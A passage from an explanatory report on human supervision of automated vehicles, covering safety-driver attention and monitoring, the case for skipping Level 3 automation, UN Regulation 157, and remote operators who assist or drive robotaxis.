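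Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, argued after the Tempe crash that supervised testing can be an acceptable risk. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, he compares the safety driver to a driving instructor with a second brake pedal. Society already lets learners practise on public roads, and a lesson from a test car improves the whole fleet rather than just one driver. Templeton considers testing acceptable if the car and its safety driver together crash no more often than an ordinary driver, since people already accept that much risk for pizza delivery.

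By Templeton's figures, ordinary drivers have a police-recorded crash every 500,000 miles and a fatal one every 80 million. To show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate was no higher than theirs, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death, roughly 40 times the distance Waymo's drivers covered in 2019. Templeton also assumes that the errors of car and driver are "reasonably independent", or even negatively correlated, because drivers concentrate harder in complex scenes. That may be true at a busy junction, but it would not have helped on the quiet road in Tempe, and Templeton concedes that drivers become complacent as the car improves.

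### Gaze monitoring

Waymo chose drivers with good records, trained them, banned handheld phones and continually monitored the drivers for drowsiness. It did all of this at once, so its results can't show which measure helped.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, recommends in its voluntary guidance on test drivers (AVSC, 2019) that companies record the driver's state and, depending on the system, sound warnings about alertness, gaze, head position and hands. It recommends that companies without live warnings review the recordings periodically.

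A live alert limits how long a driver can look away. In Tempe, Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. An alert after three seconds would have sounded with three seconds left. The car needed full braking from about 1.1 seconds before the expected impact to stop in time, so she would have had 1.9 seconds to look up, recognise the danger and brake. That is tight but possible, since she began to steer about a second after she actually looked up. An alert after five seconds would have left only one second, too little for the car to stop.

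Gaze alerts don't help when a driver sees the hazard but waits for the car to brake, as many did on the Volvo test track. Drivers can also learn to satisfy a monitor without paying attention, as owners of consumer cars do with steering-wheel reminders. Supervisors can catch this habit if they review the video before a crash happens.

### Breaks, selection and training

AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, and more frequent breaks in complex surroundings. It acknowledges that no definitive research exists on shift limits for safety drivers and refers companies to other transport rules, which allow American airline pilots eight or nine hours of flying and lorry drivers 11 hours of driving.

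Those limits were written for people actively operating a vehicle. In the vigilance experiments, detection fell within the first 10 to 45 minutes, so a break every two hours may prevent exhaustion but not the early decline. Two trained drivers in the same car could swap seats every half-hour, though nobody knows how much swapping restores attention. Breaks also have no effect on complacency, and Vasquez had been at the wheel for only about 45 minutes when the crash happened.

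AVSC's selection criteria include three years of driving experience, no serious traffic violations in the past three years, a drug test and interviews about attitude. Candidates should be interested in the technology but "not naively confident" in it. These criteria should exclude some dangerous drivers, but a clean record in ordinary driving is weak evidence that someone will monitor an automated vehicle well.

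Training moves from the classroom to a closed course and then to supervised driving on public roads. The Volvo experiments suggest that classroom training alone has little effect. Drivers who had attended a class hit the object almost as often as those who had only read a manual, and many still expected the car to brake.

Practice with real failures may change that expectation, since drivers in the simulator studies became more vigilant after their car had missed hazards. AVSC also wants crews briefed on software changes and known limitations at least once a day. After months of smooth driving, learning that the car now has trouble with parked trailers gives drivers a specific reason to doubt it.

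### Spoken tasks and deliberate faults

A company can also give its drivers a task, such as commentary driving, in which they describe hazards aloud (for example, "cyclist on the right, may pull out"). This keeps their eyes on the road and makes them predict what will happen next, and a recording shows whether they noticed a hazard.

The closest evidence is Mishler and Chen's experiment, in which occasional simple questions helped participants notice hazards, but questions that made them look around for the answer did not. A running commentary requires far more talking than answering occasional questions, which could tire drivers or slow them down in heavy traffic. Tasks on a screen are even riskier because they take drivers' eyes off the road.

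Companies can address the problem that drivers rarely see failures more directly by introducing faults deliberately. AVSC recommends doing this on closed courses and in simulators, along with frequent, random attention tests, but says companies should never evaluate drivers this way on public roads.

A simple calculation supports the ban. Suppose the software fails once every 10,000 miles, and the company inserts a dangerous fault every 100 miles to keep its drivers alert. If the drivers miss only 1% of the inserted faults, the exercise adds one uncorrected fault every 10,000 miles, creating as much danger as the software would with nobody watching. Inserting the faults on closed courses avoids this danger, but drivers there know to expect them.

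### An independent automatic brake

An automatic brake that doesn't depend on the automated driving system can act when both that system and the driver have failed. Its performance doesn't decline during a shift, as a driver's attention can. In most of Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, the factory-installed brake that Uber had disabled prevented the collision.

If a safety driver misses 20% of dangerous failures and an automatic emergency brake prevents 60% of the resulting crashes, 8% of the failures still cause a crash. The 60% must be measured on failures that the driver misses, which may also be harder than average for the brake to handle. For example, fog can cause the automated system, the driver and a camera-based brake to fail together.

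Templeton considers a weaker version, an add-on detector that only sounds a warning. He expects it to give many false alarms, because a developer with a better detector would have built it into the car. It could also encourage drivers to look away and wait for the warning. A brake that never activates in normal use should encourage this less, though drivers may still relax if they know it is there.

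The driver's controls must also work. *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (Koopman, 2024) recommends designing the takeover functions and the emergency stop button to ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for safety-critical electronics. Otherwise, a fault that disables the software could also prevent the driver from braking.

### A second person in the car

AVSC recommends at least two people in the car during early testing, so that one can concentrate on the road while the other watches the software. Templeton says that having a second person makes the work less boring, and that this person can watch the road when the driver briefly looks away. Uber had stopped using a second operator in its test cars before the Tempe crash.

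Experiments on shared monitoring are less encouraging. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), 46 people supervised a simulated chemical plant. Those who believed a partner was monitoring the same automation checked it less often than those working alone, and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task.

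Cymek and colleagues measured how this affects the pair. Thirty-six people each had 144 chances to check the automation against the raw data while doing two other tasks. The last row of this table shows a calculated result for two people, assuming that each works as hard as the participants who worked alone and that their lapses are independent.

| | Full checks out of 144 | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
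| One person working alone | 112 | 32 |
| One member of a pair | 85 | 59 |
| Both members of a pair together | 125 | 19 |
| Two independent people at full effort | 137 | 7 |

The pairs left 40% fewer cases unchecked than people working alone, but the difference was not significant. With so few participants, that is only weak evidence that a partner adds nothing. However, the pairs left almost three times as many cases unchecked as two people working independently would have. That gap seemed likely to widen, because people working alone checked slightly more as the 48 minutes went on, while people with a partner checked slightly less.

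*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments in which participants had to find failures. People who shared the task and expected only a team score found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together found no more than one person alone. When they expected individual feedback, they performed about as well as people working alone, and the pair together did better than one person. A company with two people in each car should therefore assess them separately, for instance by recording where each one looks.

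Loafing makes two watchers dependent because each one's effort is affected by the presence of the other. Difficulty makes them dependent too. Suppose that each misses 5% of the software's failures in good visibility and 55% in the dark, and that one failure in ten happens in the dark. Each then misses 10% overall, and the multiplication rule predicts that both miss 1%. In fact both miss

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 0.033

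or 3.3%. Nearly all of these joint misses happen in the dark, where a second pair of eyes has the same poor view. Two colleagues who have ridden in the same car for months may also share the belief that it will brake.

In Cymek and colleagues' simulated plant, the participants were separated by partitions and not allowed to talk. In a test car, a colleague in the next seat can see the driver pick up a phone. But either participant in the plant could correct the automation, while a passenger without a brake has to shout and wait for the driver to react. The second person may help least in the last two seconds before a crash, and most by taking over the note-taking and discouraging misconduct.

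People may also rely on software as they would on a human partner. *The Psychologist* describes an experiment in which people who worked with a robot believed they had taken responsibility for the task, but looked for defects less attentively than people who worked alone.

### What SAE J3018 and state rules require

The main American standard for safety drivers is SAE J3018, a recommended practice for testing Level 3 to 5 prototypes with a test driver on board. The latest version among this report's sources is SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), a 13-page document that incorporates AVSC's guidance. According to Koopman, it covers training, workload, route selection, pre-trip checks, driver monitoring, debriefing and incident response.

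J3018 binds a company only if the company adopts it or a regulator requires it. It also doesn't cover collecting data on how drivers perform. Koopman calls it an excellent starting point but objects that it seems to assume that trained drivers will be effective, and he wants regulators to ask companies how they measure drivers' effectiveness. AVSC announced in 2021 that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited Argo AI's selection, training and oversight of test drivers. An audit of procedures doesn't establish that drivers are effective either, because a company can follow every procedure and still have drivers who miss failures.

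States differ on where safety operators must sit. EVMagz reports that California requires those in Tesla's trials to stay in the driver's seat. Texas let Tesla start its robotaxi service in June 2025 with nobody in that seat. Burnett reports in *Tesla moves its robotaxi monitors to the driver’s seat* that Senate Bill 2807, a Texas law that took effect on 1 September 2025, introduced stricter oversight of automated vehicles.

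### Tesla's robotaxi monitors

In Austin, Tesla at first put an employee in the front passenger seat. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else*, this safety monitor could stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals, so had to change seats to drive it. Futurism reports that one monitor prevented a collision with a reversing delivery truck by tapping "Stop In Lane" on the touchscreen. Torque News reports that monitors also kept a hand near the door-release button, which observers suspected was a second stop switch.

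A stop button is enough when stopping is the right response and the car is moving slowly. It can't steer the car around a pedestrian or out of the way of a lorry behind it, and stopping in a motorway lane is itself hazardous. Tesla moved its safety monitors to the driver's seat in September 2025 as the service expanded to highways. Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* suggests that a new Texas law may explain the timing better than the expansion does.

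Tesla began public robotaxi rides with no monitor on board in January 2026 (Awan, 2026, *Tesla starts robotaxi rides without a safety monitor in Austin*). The Drive (2026) found that cars carrying monitors were following some of these robotaxis. A monitor in a following car sees less of what the robotaxi is about to do and can't reach its brake pedal. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

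Tesla withheld its descriptions of robotaxi crashes for most of a year, then released them in 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* gives all the accounts from July 2025 to March 2026. A monitor was on board in every crash.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or creeping forward | 7 |
| The software drove into a fixed or parked object | 6 |
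| A remote driver hit a fence or a barricade | 2 |
| A dog or a reversing car moved into the Tesla's path | 2 |

The crashes were mostly minor. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) gives an average speed of 5.9 miles per hour (about 9 kilometres per hour). One monitor went to hospital after a car hit the Tesla from behind.

The six collisions with objects are the best evidence about monitors, because the software was driving and the monitor didn't prevent the contact. The cars hit a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a parked tow truck and two kerbs, one of them after a puncture. Some of these, such as a kerb behind the rear wheel, would have been hard to judge from any seat. In the two remote-driving crashes, the monitor had asked for help and then did not stop the remote driver in time. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of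 Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel both times, but other accounts put monitors in the passenger seat in July 2025, when the first crash happened.

Crash rates do not show how much the monitors helped. Fortune (2026) counts 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, or one every 57,000 miles. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles without a monitor, or about one every 80,000 miles. The rate was lower without monitors, but those were later cars with newer software, and Tesla may have removed monitors first where driving was easiest. The reports also leave out crashes that monitors prevented, such as the one with the delivery truck.

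### Logging what drivers miss

A developer that wants to know its drivers' miss probability has to count prevented and unprevented crashes in the same way. Schwall and colleagues suggest giving each simulated outcome a probability instead of a yes or no. The estimate then becomes

q ≈ c / (c + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

where c is the number of crashes that followed a failure the driver could have corrected, and each p is the probability that one of the n interventions prevented a crash. An intervention that almost certainly prevented one adds nearly 1 to the total, and a precautionary one adds almost nothing.

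To calculate each p, the company needs the sensor recording, the car's position and speed, the software version and exactly when the driver acted. To learn why drivers miss failures, it also needs to know where they were looking, how long it had been since their last break, how many people were in the car, and what the light, weather and traffic were like. It should count crashes caused by an intervention separately, since they result from having a driver there.

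Disengagement counts can't replace simulated contacts as the basis for measuring how often safety drivers fail to prevent a contact. The 27 contacts that drivers avoided occurred in less than 0.1% of disengagements, so Waymo must have had more than 27,000 disengagements in 2019. Dividing the two contacts that drivers softened but didn't prevent by all disengagements would give a miss rate below one in 13,000. Dividing them by the 29 simulated contacts gives 7%, more than 900 times as high.

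Companies also count different things. California's definition, which AVSC quotes, covers only disengagements after a technical failure or when safety requires the driver to take over, so the total depends partly on what each company considers necessary for safety. A low count is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that the car drove well or that the driver was asleep or inattentive and didn't intervene when needed.

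Failures that nobody corrected are the hardest to find. A car might drift across the centre line on an empty road while the driver looks at a phone, then return to its lane without a disengagement or a crash. To count these cases, the developer has to search recordings of uneventful driving and simulate what would have happened if another car had been coming. It must then apply the same rule to near misses that drivers did correct, or the estimate will be too high.

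## The case for skipping conditional automation

A developer can select, train and dismiss its safety drivers, but it has no such control over its customers. Conditional automation (Level 3) makes the customer the backup while allowing them to look away from the road. In the 2010s, several developers concluded that they should skip this level and build cars that need no backup on board.

### Google's employee trial

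The best-known evidence comes from a trial that Google ran with its own staff before its car project became Waymo. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) is the earliest detailed first-hand account of it. In the autumn of 2012, volunteers from outside the project used Google's Lexus cars for their commutes. They drove manually onto the freeway, settled into one lane and switched on the automation. Google told them to pay constant attention and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so and knew they were on camera.

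The volunteers said the commute became less tiring. But the cameras showed one of them turning round while the car was travelling at 65 miles per hour (105 kilometres per hour) to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. Google concluded that people trust a technology very quickly once they see it work.

Chris Urmson, who led the technical work, repeated the point to the US Senate. Urmson (2016), in *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson, Director, Self-Driving Cars, Google*, cites only Google's own monthly report of October 2015 for the drivers' behaviour, so the testimony adds no independent evidence. Dave (2017), in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, reports that the nap that made the trial famous became public in October 2017, when Waymo first showed the videos. They showed people napping, putting on makeup and handling phones at up to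 56 miles per hour (90 kilometres per hour). Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said the company gave up on the feature a couple of days after the napping incident. Krafcik joined in 2015, so his account was second-hand, though the videos supported it.

Krafcik added in a speech that the trial ran in early 2013 with "dozens" of employees and ended after a few weeks (Waymo, 2019). Google had planned to sell the feature, which it called "AutoPilot" internally. Google had warned the volunteers that it would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules.

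None of these accounts gives the hours driven, the share of volunteers who looked away or the number of times anyone had to take over. They also don't compare the volunteers' behavior with how they behaved when driving manually. If 50 people had each driven for 15 hours, one nap would be a rate of one per 750 hours, but nobody could tell how much of that risk came from the automation. Google changed its plan partly for safety and partly because it wanted to serve people who can't drive.

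Retellings have changed the story. CleanTechnica's *Google/Waymo Stopped Testing Level 3 Self-Driving Tech After Testers Literally Fell Asleep* (2017) describes the system as Level 3, but it was Level 2 because Google required drivers to pay constant attention. The article also reports that several drivers fell asleep, whereas Krafcik described one in his 2019 speech.

Google's trial is better evidence against supervised motorway driving than against Level 3. Texting and putting on makeup broke Google's rules, but Level 3 permits that kind of inattention, and only the nap would clearly have broken Level 3's rules too. The trial supports the case against Level 3 indirectly, by showing that some people disengage too far to take over quickly, even after promising to watch.

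### Ford and Volvo

In February 2017, Bloomberg reported that Ford engineers were dozing off while monitoring test cars. Ford had tried bells, vibrating seats and a second engineer to keep them alert, according to Insurance Journal's reprint of the story, *Snoozing While Cruising Argues for Full Autonomy in Vehicles* (2017). Ford's product development chief, Raj Nair, said that you naturally come to trust the vehicle and "feel you don't need to be paying attention".

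Ford then called the reports of sleeping engineers inaccurate. Brzozowski (2017), in *Ford Denies Report That Engineers Are Dozing In Self-Driving Test Cars*, notes that the company did not address the alarms and conceded that high automation can give "a false sense of security". Nair's quoted words are about trust and attention, not sleep. The story is therefore well supported only in its claim that Ford's engineers struggled to stay attentive. They were also safety drivers, whose job was to watch, so their experience has the same limitation as Google's trial.

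Volvo's executives based their case on how long people need to take over. Chief executive Håkan Samuelsson told Bloomberg that research showed a delay of "two minutes or more", but he named no study. Another executive gave a range of 10 to 35 seconds in The Drive's *Volvo R&D Chief on Tesla’s Autopilot*. Drivers in the takeover experiments took over in 2.72 seconds on average. Regaining a full understanding of the traffic can take longer, but those experiments don't support a figure of two minutes.

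Volvo has raised a different objection, about responsibility. In Robotics Law Journal's *Level 3 Automation* (2017), a safety communication manager at Volvo argues that Level 3 confuses people because they needn't monitor the car but must still act as its fallback. Volvo promised to accept liability at Level 4. Seppelt and Victor (2016), in *Potential Solutions to Human Factors Challenges in Road Vehicle Automation*, propose that developers remove the ambiguity by offering only shared driving, in which the driver is always responsible, and delegated driving, in which nobody expects the driver to step in. A less drastic option in the same chapter is to keep Levels 2 and 3 and design them as well as possible.

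Skipping a level proved harder than these companies expected. Volvo had set a 2020 date for a car that needed no human intervention, and Ford had set a 2021 date for one without a steering wheel, but neither company met its date. In 2022 Ford closed Argo AI, the company developing its driverless system, and moved its spending to Levels 2 and 3. Skipping Level 3 can therefore leave customers with Level 2 for many years, though the delay doesn't refute the safety argument.

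### Testing the argument

The argument is a dilemma. Level 3 lets the driver stop watching the road, but when the system reaches its limits, the driver must take over promptly and drive competently. If the car can keep itself safe until the driver is ready, it hardly needs the driver. If it can't, its safety depends on a driver who may not have been watching.

The claim about inattention is true by definition, but only up to a point, because a Level 3 user must stay awake and able to respond, and staying awake may be difficult on a long drive. Participants in Figalová and colleagues' study reported being slightly sleepier at Level 3, by 0.8 points on a nine-point scale, but the difference appeared within 17 minutes.

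The claim about needing a human who responds promptly doesn't account for silent failures, in which the system gives no warning. A passenger in a Level 4 car is no more likely to catch one than a Level 3 user who is reading, so skipping Level 3 doesn't solve that problem. In both kinds of car, the developer has to make silent failures rare enough to be acceptable with nobody watching.

The rest of the argument depends on how the car's own stop compares with a human takeover. Suppose the car has recognised a limit and issued a takeover request, and that it will stop by itself if nobody responds. Let h be the probability that the driver doesn't respond, b the probability that a driver who does respond causes a crash, and s the probability that the automatic stop leads to one. Then

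P(crash with a driver as backup) = h × s + (1 − h) × b

If the car always stops by itself, the probability is s. The driver therefore lowers the risk only if b is smaller than s, whatever the value of h. Even a driver who always responds doesn't help if taking over is more dangerous than stopping. This table uses invented figures, with h at 2% and b at 0.1%.

| Where the car can stop | Crash risk of the stop (s) | Crash risk with a driver as backup |
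|---|---|---|
| In a fast motorway lane | 1% | 0.12% |
| In a slow lane | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| On a wide hard shoulder | 0.01% | 0.098% |

A car that can keep itself safe for ten seconds may still be far from able to manage without a human. If it can then only stop in a fast lane, having a driver available reduces the risk more than eightfold. The argument that such a car doesn't need a human is convincing only if the car can reliably reach a safe place. In that case, asking the driver to take over can even increase the risk, though the driver would still be useful for finishing the trip.

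The second half is convincing when the warning is as short as it was on the Volvo test track, where even drivers who were supposed to be watching often failed. Defenders of Level 3 reply that the warning can be much longer. Amnon Shashua, co-founder of the supplier Mobileye, told Bloomberg that 30 seconds is "quite a long time" even for someone waking up.

Neither side had crash data in 2017. According to Insurance Journal, Nidhi Kalra of the research organisation RAND told Congress that there was some evidence that Level 3 might increase crashes, but not enough to justify a ban.

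### UN Regulation 157

International rules now require most of what the defenders proposed. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway without supervision. The United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation, which took effect in January 2021.

The regulation limits these systems to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version capped the speed at 60 kilometres per hour. The cap rose to 130 in January 2023, but a system may exceed 60 only if it can change lanes during an automatic stop. In the formula, this means the regulation requires a lower s for speeds above 60.

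The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and sets out what the car must do after issuing one.

| Time since the request | Required behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal with a sound or vibration, close any film or game on the built-in screens, and keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthen the warning and add a physical one, such as vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin an automatic stop if the driver has not taken over |

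During the stop, the car switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It must choose the safest stopping place it can reach, which may be its own lane.

These ten seconds are a minimum wait before the car starts to stop, but the problem may be less than ten seconds away. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. Driving for ten seconds and then braking to a stop at the normal limit takes about 200 metres at 60 kilometres per hour and about 520 metres at 130.

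When something unexpected happens, such as a load falling from a lorry, the car issues a takeover request as soon as it detects the hazard, however close it is. The driver may then have far less than ten seconds, so the regulation makes the car responsible for avoiding the crash. The car must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any of its operating speeds, and it must brake as hard as necessary in an emergency. A Level 3 car that meets these requirements doesn't need the driver to react quickly to the hazards it detects.

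The exception is a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a fault in the brakes. The regulation then allows the car to begin stopping immediately, even if it can no longer meet the other requirements. The car only has to "aim at" a safe handover. The dilemma still applies, because an inattentive person may have to act at once. The regulation depends on such failures being very rare.

The car must also check that the driver is available. It needs at least two signs within the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement. If it doesn't detect them, it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. If a car uses all the time allowed, a driver who falls asleep can go 55 seconds before the automatic stop begins, during which a car at 130 kilometres per hour covers about two kilometres. Google's sleeping volunteer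 was the only safeguard against the software's errors, whereas this car has to handle the road by itself throughout. The main added danger is a severe failure during those 55 seconds.

Another rule is meant to stop drivers from taking over before they understand the situation. After a takeover request, grabbing the wheel switches the system off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road. A driver can still override the system by steering firmly. After a takeover, the car is not allowed to switch automatically to continuous steering or speed assistance, which prevents a driver from handing over to a Level 2 system by mistake.

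These rules make Level 3 cars resemble the cars that critics of Level 3 wanted to build instead. In IBTimes UK's *Volvo dig at Tesla Autopilot exposes issues with categorising autonomous car technologies*, Volvo's Trent Victor says the company's self-driving car would take responsibility and stop "if you don't take over". A regulated Level 3 car also has to stop in that case. The two still differ in how safely they can stop, how well they cope with severe failures and who is liable.

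The regulation may become less important. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), a UN working party put forward a proposal for a vote in June 2026 that would exempt systems already approved under a broader regulation on automated driving.

### What happened to Level 3 cars

Few customers have been able to buy a Level 3 car. Audi developed a traffic-jam system for speeds of up to about 60 kilometres per hour, but abandoned it in 2020 without activating it for customers. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons in Japan from March 2021 with a system that worked in jams at up to 50 kilometres per hour. Honda stopped building the Legend about a year later, when it closed the factory. BMW introduced a system for speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour on its 7 Series in Germany in 2024.

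Mercedes-Benz took Level 3 furthest with Drive Pilot, an option on the S-Class and the electric EQS. Carscoops reports that it worked at up to 95 kilometres per hour in Germany but only 60 in the United States. WardsAuto adds that in the United States it was limited to California and Nevada. In January 2026, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes-Benz had withdrawn Drive Pilot, at least temporarily.

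The reported reasons are commercial and regulatory. Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the system's value to customers and US regulation, which requires state-by-state certification. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* mentions rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers. Heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* reports that too few buyers wanted a system with a low top speed, many restrictions and a duty to take over within seconds. None of these explanations involves a crash. In June 2025, Mercedes-Benz was still updating the software so that drivers could use the system in more situations, including some construction zones (Mercedes-Benz USA, 2025).

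Safety played an indirect part in Mercedes-Benz's withdrawal. Limiting Level 3 to low speeds and certain roads makes it easier to defend on safety grounds, but less useful to a customer who wants to read on the way to work. The withdrawal therefore shows how hard it is to sell a cautious Level 3 system, but not whether drivers took over safely.

Such small fleets also drive too little to show whether conditional automation is safe. If each of Honda's 100 cars covered 1,000 kilometres a year in automated mode, the fleet would cover 100,000 kilometres a year. At the average American rate of police-reported crashes, it would have about one crash every eight years, so even a crash-free record would reveal very little about its safety.

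The next Level 3 systems are meant to work at higher speeds. Mercedes-Benz is developing one for speeds of up to 81 miles per hour (130 kilometres per hour), the maximum under the UN regulation. According to WardsAuto, it will mainly add backup systems for steering, braking and power to the company's current hardware. Heise does not expect Level 3 to return in the present S-Class. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would offer "eyes-off" motorway driving from 2028, and Ford, which once intended to skip Level 3, announced its own eyes-off system for the same year.

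Higher speeds would make Level 3 more attractive to buyers but harder to justify on safety grounds. A car at 130 kilometres per hour has 4.7 times the kinetic energy of one at 60, and stopping automatically in a lane is more dangerous in fast traffic. Whether these systems are safer with a driver as backup will depend largely on how reliably they can reach the hard shoulder.

### What skipping Level 3 leaves in place

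Driverless operation still relies on a human backup, who works remotely instead of in the car. But a car that can wait for a remote assistant doesn't depend on anyone taking over within seconds, so the argument against Level 3 applies much more directly to remote driving than to remote assistance.

A more serious objection is that partial automation stays on sale. Mercedes-Benz replaced Drive Pilot with a system it calls Level 2++, which steers in city traffic and on motorways while the driver supervises, and planned to sell it throughout the United States. Carmakers already had an incentive to sell Level 2 systems in 2020, when Canellas and Haga pointed out that Level 2 was the highest level many states allowed without formal regulation.

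Manufacturers also have a legal reason to prefer Level 2. Under UN rules, Level 2 systems assist the driver but never replace them, and the driver remains responsible for control. Volvo considered this clarity an advantage over Level 3. But knowing who is responsible doesn't keep people attentive. Google's volunteers became inattentive even after signing a promise to watch the road.

If a manufacturer skips Level 3 because people stop paying attention, but then sells a more capable Level 2 system, it still has the problem that Google observed. A driver who will look at a phone in a traffic jam regardless of the rules is probably safer in an approved Level 3 car, which must be able to stop for a blocked lane by itself, than in a Level 2 car, which relies on the driver to notice what it misses.

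## Remote operators who see through the vehicle's own sensors

A driverless car can stop and signal for help, but the remote operator who responds sees only what the car transmits. In early 2026, seven American developers described their use of remote staff in letters to Senator Edward Markey. One letter, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), compares the staff who assist Aurora's driverless lorries to dispatchers who advise human drivers. The letters describe how the systems are meant to work but contain almost no figures on how well they work.

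### One request, from the vehicle to the operator and back

Motional's letter gives the example of a robotaxi that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area. The car detects that it needs help, stops, and sends a request with a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The operator can access the exterior cameras and sensors, but not those in the cabin. The operator can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again before moving, and stays where it is if something is in the way. If the operator can't solve the problem, Motional may send someone to the car.

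Waymo's cars sometimes send requests to remote agents even when they could confidently proceed, because more context might help. Each request goes to an agent certified for that type of question. The answer arrives within "a matter of seconds", and the car keeps making its own decisions while it waits. According to Waymo's letter, the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.

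The agent may answer a simple question, such as whether the cabin is clean, or suggest a path around an obstacle. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, the operator's screen shows what the automated driving system detects and its planned actions. May Mobility's operators mostly approve or suggest manoeuvres that the company has not cleared the car to do by itself.

In all of these designs, the software can delay or refuse the human's suggestions. Waymo describes a car that received a suggested path but waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

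The mix of requests changes as the software improves. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022, compared with about 6% now. The company attributes the drop to better lane changing and avoidance. The remaining requests may be harder on average, so operators could make more errors per request even if their skill stays the same.

### Remote driving at low speed

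Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that reports letting remote staff drive its cars on public roads. According to Tesla's letter, this is a last resort. An operator can first move the car a short distance forwards or backwards, restart its systems or change its destination. If none of that works, the operator can take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving, and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour (16 kilometres per hour). The car's software checks the connection quality before the operator takes control.

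Waymo has built a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the hard shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with fixed steering angles. In February 2026 Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

A remote assistant who suggests a bad path does no harm if the car detects the danger and doesn't follow the suggestion. The car can also brake for a cyclist the assistant never saw. A remote driver steers and brakes the car directly, within limits set by the software, so a misjudged distance can lead to a collision within a second or two.

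### What the operator shares with the vehicle

A remote operator can correct the software when it misinterprets a clear image. If mud covers the lens or the sun blinds the camera, the operator has no other view, while a person in the car could get out and look.

An operator who depends on video may see less than the car's sensors detect. In the Tempe crash, the car's radar detected Elaine Herzberg more than three seconds before she became visible in the car's video. The video made the road look darker than it was, so a remote operator watching it would have been less likely to see her than an attentive person at the wheel.

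Compression can make the operator's picture worse. The video is sent over a mobile connection whose capacity varies, and systems commonly reduce the resolution or the number of frames per second when capacity drops. The onboard software works with the original images, so it may be able to detect a thin chain across a car park entrance, or a dark coat at night, that the operator can't see.

The vehicle also influences what the operator looks for. An operator who sees a proposed path and boxes around detected objects may check those objects and overlook one that the software missed, as a radiologist may skim the unmarked parts of an X-ray. A narrow question from the vehicle is quick to answer but directs attention to one detail. An operator asked whether a lorry is parked may answer correctly but not mention the person stepping out from behind it.

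Remote operation depends on the mobile link, and the companies have planned for losing it. Waymo, Motional, Nuro and Zoox say that their cars can reach a safe state without a connection, and Aurora's lorries are supposed to pull off the motorway if nobody answers. Waymo and Zoox also have several operations centres so that one can take over when another has to close, but this doesn't help if the mobile network fails in the city where the cars are.

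### How far a car travels during the delay

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, includes a table comparing the delays the companies disclosed in their letters and later correspondence. The last three columns give the distance a car travels during each delay.

| | One-way delay | At 50 km/h | At 10 mph | At 2 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, American centres (median) | 150 ms | 2.1 m | 0.7 m | 0.13 m |
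| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.8 m | 0.9 m | 0.18 m |
| Waymo, overseas centres (median) | 250 ms | 3.5 m | 1.1 m | 0.22 m |
| Motional, vehicle to operator | 300 ms | 4.2 m | 1.3 m | 0.27 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 4.6 m | 1.5 m | 0.30 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 6.9 m | 2.2 m | 0.45 m |

May Mobility's delay is normally 100 to 140 milliseconds. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures, though delay matters most for Tesla because its operators can drive its vehicles remotely.

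A remote driver sees the picture late, and the steering command then takes time to reach the car. At Motional, which does not use remote driving, the command would add 80 milliseconds to the picture's 300-millisecond delay, for a total of 380. The driver can't see the effect of a steering correction until that time has passed, and may turn the wheel too far in the meantime.

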